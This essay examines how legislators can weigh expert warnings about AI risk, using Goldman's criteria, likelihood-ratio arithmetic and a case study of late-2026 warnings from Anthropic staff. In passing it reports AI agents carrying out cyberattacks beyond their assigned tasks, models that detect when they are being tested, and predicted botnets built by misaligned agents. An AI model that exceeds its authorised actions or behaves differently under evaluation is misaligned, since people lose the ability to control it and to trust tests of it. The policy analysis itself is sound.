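# Whom policymakers can trust to tell real AI threats from overstated ones

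## How a policymaker can judge experts without being one

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on claims about what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. These claims come from the companies that build the systems, advocacy groups, university researchers and government bodies. They cover threats ranging from biological weapons, computer attacks and lost jobs to human extinction. Some of the warnings are sound and others are overstated. Officials who misjudge them may burden an industry without protecting anyone, or leave the public exposed to a real threat.

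Many of the claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the evidence about them comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer usually runs its own tests and writes up the results in a document called a system card. An outsider who wants to contest the results may lack access to the model, the tests or both.

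Suppose a computer scientist testifies to a legislator that AI could soon help an amateur make a pathogen, and another, with as many publications, calls that a fantasy. Both sound sure. The legislator cannot follow the technical argument and won't learn enough machine learning to do so before the vote. Actual disagreements among experts are at least this wide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who puts it at effectively zero. At the hearing, the legislator can observe each expert's credibility, the degree to which an audience believes them. But she needs to know their reliability, how often their claims turn out to be right, and the two can differ greatly.

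### Goldman's five sources of evidence

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to decide which expert to trust without becoming an expert: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by the people who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was only moderately hopeful about these, and all five are harder to use when the subject is AI.

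Policymakers mostly can't judge an expert's arguments directly. Goldman separates exoteric statements, which an outsider can check, from esoteric ones, which only a specialist can, and an expert's case consists largely of the second kind. But a policymaker can watch how experts respond to each other. If one witness answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. With AI, a company's witness may also be describing tests on a model that nobody else has used. A critic then can't rebut the claims because he has no access to the model, and the legislator may mistake the company's access for expertise.

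Legislators often don't get much of an argument to judge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US federal rules and requests for information related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from individual businesses. Officials can't tell from a citation count whether the cited work supports a claim, but if a claim has no citation, they have no source to check.

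The number of experts who agree matters only if they would have had some chance of catching an error. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. A thousand people who believe whatever the guru believes give no more reason to accept it than the guru alone. In AI, it is hard even to get a count, and witnesses on either side can truthfully cite the same survey. Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning or safety backgrounds and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

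The split by profession is sharper. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship, so their agreement with one another may partly reflect shared training. Only about 10% of the people Field approached replied. Tran and colleagues point out that no single body is positioned to form an expert consensus on AI, so policymakers have no obvious place to send the question. They also found that 41.9% of the research citations in the comments were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review when cited.

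Goldman treats credentials as a sign of agreement among experts, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what they consider basic. This is a problem in AI, where two communities consider different things basic. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that very capable AI systems, even if they were built for different purposes, would seek some of the same intermediate things, such as keeping themselves running. The safety researchers knew less about some machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. So a distinguished professor may dismiss an argument before a committee without ever having studied it, and a safety researcher may misjudge what current methods can do. Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with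 safety concepts, and suggests that better knowledge of them would change minds. It might, but the same pattern would appear if people who already worry are more likely to read the safety literature.

A policymaker can also consider an expert's financial interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can appear without anyone lying. An official who knows nothing about oncology can still use it, because everybody knows that drug companies benefit from favourable findings. An AI company's interest is much less clear. A firm that calls its own model dangerous might be advertising the model's power, seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or admitting something that hurts it, and informed people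 disagree about which. Advocacy groups and academics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its findings to win funding, and that outsiders have great difficulty detecting a bias that everyone in the field shares.

The underlying fear is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to govern. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own organisations' work, though they had expected businesses to do it more. The 38 commenters who produced 54.8% of all self-citations were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Discounting what companies say is therefore too crude a rule, at least for written comments. Lobbying and private meetings leave no such record, and Tran and colleagues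 don't claim to have ruled out capture there.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something about the subject. This method works when answers arrive soon and often, which they don't for claims about AI catastrophe. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, which is too long for today's policymakers to wait for the result. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, also points to evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are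 not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even chance. That is a reason to look for a track record on the particular kind of question at issue rather than trust a reputation earned elsewhere. Experts can build such a record on AI claims that people can check, such as whether a given model can break into a test network or whether employment in an occupation fell last year.

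### Signal and noise in numbers

A warning is evidence of a threat only to the extent that its source would have kept quiet if the threat weren't real, so a warning the source would have given anyway is not evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An official can update a starting estimate of the claim's probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

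Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alleged threats are real, so any one of them has a 5% chance of being real. An excitable source warns about 90% of the real threats and 60% of the unreal ones, which comes to 45 justified warnings and 570 false ones. When this source warns about a threat, the chance that the threat is real is 45 in 615, or about 7%. An official therefore learns very little from the warning, even though the source catches nearly all the real threats.

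A different checker, who confirms 80% of real threats and 10% of unreal ones, would miss more real threats. But this checker would make 40 correct confirmations and 95 mistaken ones, so a confirmation would raise the chance that a threat is real from 5% to about 30%.

| What the official hears | Rate if the threat is real | Rate if it is unreal | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the threat is real |
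|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 5% |
| The excitable source warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 7% |
| A checker confirms | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 30% |
| A second, independent checker also confirms | 80% | 10% | 64 | about 77% |
| A second checker repeats the first | 100% | 100% | 8 | about 30% |

The last two rows are Goldman's guru again. Goldman proves the point with the same arithmetic. Call the threat H and the two experts X and Y. The ratio for their joint agreement is

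[P(X agrees | H) ÷ P(X agrees | not H)] × [P(Y agrees | X agrees, H) ÷ P(Y agrees | X agrees, not H)]

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether the threat is real or not.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second checker reads the first one's report and does a little testing of its own, so that after a first confirmation it agrees 90% of the time if the threat is real and 60% if it isn't. Its agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if the threat is real, which raises the chance of a real threat from about 30% to about 39%, well short of 77%. By the same logic, three institutes that assess a new model by reading its system card count as roughly one source, the developer. Officials do better to ask what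 each expert looked at before asking how many agree.

A policymaker can also learn from the absence of an alarm. The chance that a threat is real falls to about 1.3% when the excitable source says nothing, and to about 1.2% when the checker tests and fails to confirm it. The two are almost equally useful in these cases, so it would be a mistake to ignore an alarmist altogether.

The least certain number in the example is the 5%, because nobody has a list of 1,000 comparable AI threats from which to count the real ones. An official who starts at 1% ends up at about 7% after one confirmation from the checker, while a colleague who starts at 20% ends up at about 67%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they will vote differently. Two more independent confirmations would bring them to about 84% and 99%, which is close enough for most purposes. That takes three independent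 checks in total, and for many AI claims nobody has done even one.

### What a false alarm and a miss cost

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do until they add the costs of being wrong. Let F be the cost of acting against a threat that turns out to be unreal, and M the harm that action would have prevented if the threat is real, less what the action itself costs. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected waste:

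p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a real threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, action makes sense when the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. The excitable source's 7% falls short of that threshold, while the checker's 30% exceeds it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and only the second independent confirmation raises the probability above it. No single standard of evidence can therefore suit every measure. Ordering a company to run another test does little harm if the threat is unreal, so weak evidence can justify it. Banning a model's release does much more harm if the threat is unreal, so it requires stronger evidence.

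The bar also depends on how effective the measure is. If a measure costs the same but prevents only half the harm, the bar in the nine-to-one case rises from 10% to 20%.

If the harm from missing a real threat (M) is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies action. When a miss would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A source who wants action can get it by exaggerating either the harm or its probability, so an official needs somebody to check both. A company that exaggerates the cost of a proposed rule raises the probability needed to justify action. Field notes that errors run both ways, since doubt about climate science delayed policy and undue alarm about AI could mean missed opportunities. Checking also takes time, during which a real threat may arrive. People in AI policy call the choice between acting early on thin evidence and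 waiting for proof that may come too late the evidence dilemma.

### Who could do the checking

To use Goldman's list well, an official would have to know whether two laboratories' tests are independent, or whether a string of correct predictions was hard to make. Judging that takes some of the expertise she lacks. Goldman ended by asking what kinds of "communicational intermediaries" might turn blind trust into something better. An intermediary here is a person or body that examines technical claims for decision-makers who cannot do so themselves.

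Much of the vocabulary for the roles that expert advisers play comes from the science-policy scholar Roger Pielke. *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (Pielke, 2015) summarises these roles. An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for one policy, which narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out the range of options and evidence, and may widen the choice. Pielke's example is a travel website, which lists the available flights and leaves the traveller to pick. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. Strictly, "is this threat real?" is a question for an arbiter and "what could we do about it?" is one for an honest broker, but a single body may have to handle both.

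Pielke considers advocates essential to democracy, but in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007) he warns that they often act as stealth issue advocates, presenting a preferred policy as if it were simply what the science shows. He also doubts that any individual can be an honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and no one knows everything relevant. He instead recommends committees with good connections to policymakers. The members would need to disagree with one another, or relying on the committee would be like following a single guru.

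Some scholars think the ideal of the honest broker asks too much. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". On this view, all analysis serves some interests and values over others, and a good analyst admits this and still tries to help solve the common problem. The objection has force when someone must decide which options to include, but less when the question is whether a model completed a task under stated conditions, because a partisan and her opponent can run the same test.

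An intermediary's correct advice helps only if someone uses it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) concluded that efforts to inform policy with science are more likely to work when people see the information as salient, credible and legitimate all at once. Its evidence came from fields such as farming, fisheries and water management, and included more than 30 case studies according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the three terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice the decision-maker faces, at the time she faces it, credible if she finds it technically adequate, and legitimate if she thinks the process is fair to the people it affects.

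Advice that lacks one of the three qualities can fail even if it has the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Cash and colleagues stress that all three qualities are judgments an audience makes, often "by proxy", from who took part or which organisation endorsed the result. Those judgments can be wrong, and the research explains why officials listen to some advice and not to other advice, but not whether the advice they listen to is correct.

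The three qualities also conflict. An intermediary that works closely with officials learns what they need to know, but its findings may look political. If it keeps its distance to protect its scientific standing, it may answer a question nobody in government is asking. An organisation that tests frontier models faces the same problem with developers too, who hold the models it needs to examine and have an interest in what it finds.

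## Warnings from inside AI companies, September to December 2026

In September 2026, several people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Members of the US Congress had to decide how seriously to take them. Few members could judge the technical case, and the people making it worked for, or had just left, a company preparing to go public.

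The warnings began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly.

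Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Hubinger's job as alignment science lead. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models do not pose this threat, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

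Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, but only the last four months at Anthropic, which is why some news accounts say he worked at Anthropic for three years and others say four months. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was not a safety researcher, and a friend had once tried unsuccessfully to persuade him to leave pretraining because of its dangers.

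Many people called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future. That is milder than his post, unless he thinks taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. He also told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure.

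Coxon's testimony was mostly about what his colleagues believed. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, confirmed that they held those beliefs. But "the people building AI" is a large group, and the people in industry whom Field surveyed in 2025 leaned towards thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Coxon was in a better position to know what people at two companies told each other than to judge whether they were right.

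### What Coxon gave up by resigning

Anthropic's employees don't own any of their stock until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left two months before that, and told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, a political scientist asked him why. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he replied with the words in its title and agreed that the shares were "blood money". He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research.

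An official can't infer much about Coxon's sincerity from his OpenAI shares, because talk of extinction could raise their value by making AI companies look powerful or lower it by frightening investors. His Anthropic stock is better evidence, because he would have been richer if he had waited two months before writing his posts, whatever they did to the share price. He may have wanted attention or a new career, but the simplest explanation is that he meant what he said.

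An insider who forfeits a fortune to raise an alarm may be sincere and still be wrong. In an invented example, sincere insiders would raise the alarm 30% of the time if a threat is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Insiders would also raise it for selfish reasons another 20% of the time, whether or not the threat is real. An official who can't tell the two kinds of alarm apart faces a likelihood ratio of 50 to 40, or 1.25, which raises her estimate of the chance that the threat is real from 5% to about 6%. If the forfeited fortune convinces her that the alarm is sincere, the ratio becomes 30 to 20, or 1.5, and her estimate rises to about 7% instead.

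She has learned almost all she can about the man's motives but almost nothing about the threat. To get further, she would need some reason to think sincere insiders are usually right to be alarmed. Their estimates of the danger aren't reassuring, because they differ widely. Alexander reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million, puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%. Both men seem sincere, but at least one of their estimates is wrong.

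### Congress reacts, and Amodei asks for a slowdown

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

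Political leaders were in less of a hurry. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered AI regulation urgent. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported on 15 September that President Trump had called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Judging warnings by how extreme they are is natural for a busy person, and it will usually give the right answer if most extreme predictions are false, but it would also reject the rare true one.

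On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive also called for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gave two reasons, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The second was that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had made cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned tasks, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

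Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

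Six weeks later, on 24 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even lawmakers and White House advisers who like AI wished its chief executives would stop talking and build safe products. They complained that the executives swung between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in one appearance. The complaint about the swings was fair. Amodei's essay opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, then moves on to loss of control and bioterrorism. A person can believe both, but the combination gives politicians little to tell voters.

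Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei earlier that month to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary" and his instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion of superintelligence. Moreno was objecting to the warnings' effect on the public, but a true warning can cause panic too. Other complaints in Curi's article were about Anthropic's conduct. Administration officials were angry that the company had been slow to tell them about safety incidents that affected government websites, though Anthropic said that it briefed them once its reviews were complete. Anthropic had also proposed a bill that would override some state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides, and one of its policy officials then backed away from parts of the bill. These complaints are relevant to whether officials will believe Anthropic's next warning, but not to whether AI could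 kill anyone.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in a sale that raised $81.3 billion. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he announced Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company needed the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued.

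This time he wanted a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei thinks federal legislation should contain:

- Companies would assess risks, and under UA.News's account would do so before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test and audit models, and a regulator could block the release of one that was too dangerous.
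- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would restrain the use of AI to build more capable AI. Amodei suggested that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this. Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days in the meantime.
- The law would provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

### Marketing, distraction and capture

Critics have accused the companies of several quite different things, and evidence for one of them can count against another.

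One charge is that the warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds capable enough for business use. The timing fits this charge, since one essay came out before the share sale and the other just after. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company's own documents are the only evidence that it delayed anything, and it decides when it is ready to resume. New models kept reaching customers in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't be attributed to the essay.

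The same blogger found the best evidence on the other side. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month to a new model's pretraining. It presented the delay as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. False statements in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something. An official can reasonably believe this too, without believing that six weeks makes much difference to safety.

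Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in the magazine *The American Prospect*, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, that OpenAI and Anthropic might want to slow down because they are burning through so much investment. This is nearly the reverse of the charge that the warnings are marketing, since a company that had to stop for lack of cash would hardly impress investors. The explanation fits Anthropic poorly, though it might fit OpenAI better. Karpf (2026), who is no admirer of Anthropic, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had just managed two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. Altman said in September that he would not take OpenAI public that year because of "everything happening with safety", but an executive might also say that if the accounts weren't ready.

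The people who call these warnings a distraction want AI regulated. In the British magazine Prospect, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology in use today and the power of the companies behind it. The linguist Emily Bender objects that news coverage treats people in the industry as the experts, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and labels their critics sceptics. Prospect itself lists lost jobs, stolen intellectual property and data centres' energy use among AI's present harms.

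Bender has a good point about who counts as an expert. Coxon's work on pretraining didn't qualify him to say how governments would respond to a dangerous system or how easily anyone could shut it down. But the charge that warnings about a distant danger distract from present problems doesn't settle whether that danger is real. There was also little sign in the first week that Congress neglected present problems for future ones. The only AI-related bill House leaders planned to bring to a vote was about data centres.

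Another concern is regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Wimbish and Dayen say the proposals in Amodei's first essay would let the biggest firms coordinate openly, which they call the making of a cartel. Competitors usually need a strong justification for agreeing to produce less or more slowly, and Amodei conceded that some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.

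An official can test the capture charge by reading what the company asks for. Rules that protected Anthropic would probably shield it from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the second essay, Amodei says that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Those would be strange requests if the aim were capture. But the bill Anthropic had promoted in October included some federal override of state law, and rich companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones. The charge therefore has some support, mostly from the plan for companies to coordinate.

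Even conclusive evidence of regulatory capture would not change how serious the threat is. If frontier models are dangerous enough that only a few closely watched firms should build them, a law restricting development to those firms would benefit Anthropic and everyone else. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but still thinks that the head of the company currently winning the race shouldn't set its pace.

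### The reply that they always said this

Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be very stupid.

His second reason is the best documented. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2014, before he had any business in the field, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. These warnings are unlikely to have been invented as a sales pitch,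 because the men who gave them had no AI products to sell until years later.

This answers the claim that the executives made up the danger to sell AI. It does much less to defend their proposals, because someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that benefits them. In the same 2015 post, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably counted himself among the good guys. A few months later he said that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

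People who said that AI could destroy humanity in 2013 or 2015, when it could do very little, would very likely say so in 2026 whatever had happened in between. Their long record is evidence that they are sincere, but it also means an official learns little from their general warning that she couldn't have heard a decade ago. The new information is what changed their minds recently. Amodei says he became convinced over a few months that investing in prevention was no longer enough, and he names two developments that an outsider could look into. Those developments deserve more of an official's time than another statement that the risk is grave.

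Alexander's first reason, that unaffiliated experts share the worry, would be stronger if those experts were less connected to the companies. He cites a large survey of AI researchers, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI research. But Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, and Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, came from OpenAI and had written a well-known safety paper with Amodei. Coxon's fear of AI was shaped in part by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he read at school. This doesn't mean that they copied one another's conclusions, and Bengio is a counterexample to the idea that only people with company ties are afraid. But an official who treats each of them as an independent source will count some of the same arguments several times.

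If Alexander is right that people outside the companies are as worried as people inside, working inside seems to add little. Yet much of the alarm in September rested on the idea that Coxon and Hubinger had seen something outsiders hadn't, and they may have. Coxon told Mills that his daily work had come to involve models that detect when people are testing them. But that is a claim about how models behave, so evaluators with access could check it without trusting him.

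The warnings brought Anthropic a good deal of trouble in Washington, including proposals to ban what it was trying to build, but they didn't stop it from carrying out the largest share sale in history. On that evidence, the warnings were neither ruinous nor obviously profitable, and officials would do better not to rely much on them either way.

### Predictions with deadlines

The deadline for at least one of Amodei's predictions has already passed. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The six months ended in September 2025.

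Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and whether his prediction came true depends on that. The prediction was most likely to hold at his own company, which had the tools and was enthusiastic about using them. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, so the company still seems to have been short of 90% eight months after the later deadline. The share across all software worldwide was presumably much lower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the safer claim that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

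The prediction was wrong, but much closer to the truth than many people thought at the time. An official who took it literally would have prepared too early, while one who dismissed it as sales talk would have been proved wrong a year later, at least about the companies she was trying to regulate.

Confident skeptics have been wrong too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn this, because no text explains anything so obvious. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it answers such questions easily. LeCun could reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding, but he chose the example himself and made the prediction without qualification.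 His broader view that language models won't reach human-level intelligence is still in dispute.

Each man had knowledge that few officials could match, and each was overconfident. Neither result is much evidence about extinction, but both are part of the kind of track record that Goldman wanted novices to look for. The warnings of autumn 2026 will add to that record only where someone can check whether they came true.

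| Claim | Deadline | Result, or how anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: text alone will never teach a model that an object moves with its table | None | Wrong by March 2023 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of "the code" | September 2025 | Missed, apparently even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, September 2026: misaligned agents could create lasting botnets and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | September 2027 at the latest | Security researchers would notice, but "could" survives if nothing happens |
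| Coxon, September 2026: things could be out of control | End of 2027 | No agreed test |
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Ten safe years would barely count against him |

Amodei's claim about a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, is the most useful of the new predictions because it is specific and the deadline is close. He weakened it by saying that AI agents could "potentially" carry out such an attack. If September 2027 passes without one, he can say that companies took precautions, perhaps because of his essay, and he might be right.

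Hubinger's estimate is the hardest to check. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance still expects humanity to survive nine times in ten, compared with every time for someone who gives it no chance. Ten uneventful years would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which should barely change anyone's view. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the estimate. To assess this kind of claim, an official has to look at the steps that would lead to disaster and identify which ones people can test now.

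### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Critics can have a low opinion of AI companies and still believe that AI is dangerous. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* reports that Evan Greer, who directs the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, told people to heed the executives' warnings and then said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". The two remarks are compatible if Greer thinks that AI is dangerous for reasons that don't depend on the executives' word, and that the executives would write bad rules for it. Representative Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, made a similar point when he told Curi that nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions that keep people safe.

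Others trust the AI companies' expertise but reject the warnings coming from inside them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to understand it, and he wanted any regulation to be a partnership with them. Yet he showed little alarm at what some of them were saying. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang's company sells the chips that others use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. Officials who discount Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

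Opinion polls about AI may not show whether people believe those who warn about it. Curi cites an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society, and treats it as a sign that the companies have failed to win people over. Somebody might give that answer because she believes Hubinger, because she thinks Hubinger's employer will put her out of work, or because there is a data centre near her home. To find out whether people believe the warnings, a pollster has to ask separately about those who give them, ideally with different questions about their honesty and their knowledge, since Greer would rate the executives quite differently on each.

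If the public fears AI but trusts the companies, a legislator can let them help write the rules. If the public distrusts the companies too, she needs someone else who understands the technology. Lieu replied that, by Johnson's reasoning, Congress could never have overseen medicine, energy or aeroplanes. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a select committee on AI so that its members could, in the lawmaker's words, "do that work for me".

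## How the US Congress gets technical advice, and who pays for it

In 2026, some members of Congress wanted someone to examine AI for them. Congress once had an office for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees and stopped funding in 1995. Members now get technical advice from two larger agencies that have other duties, from the National Academies, and from outside groups, companies and fellows paid by someone other than Congress.

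### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it was tired of relying on experts with a stake in its decisions. In the 1960s these were mostly government scientists. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by Congress's in-house research department, the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". A committee that asks an AI company about its own model today is in much the same position.

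To keep OTA from serving one party, Congress put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. An advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies reviewed OTA's work when the board asked.

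For each study, OTA's staff agreed on the questions with contractors and an outside panel, heard from organised interest groups and sent the draft to reviewers. The report then set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending any, which made OTA close to what Pielke calls an honest broker.

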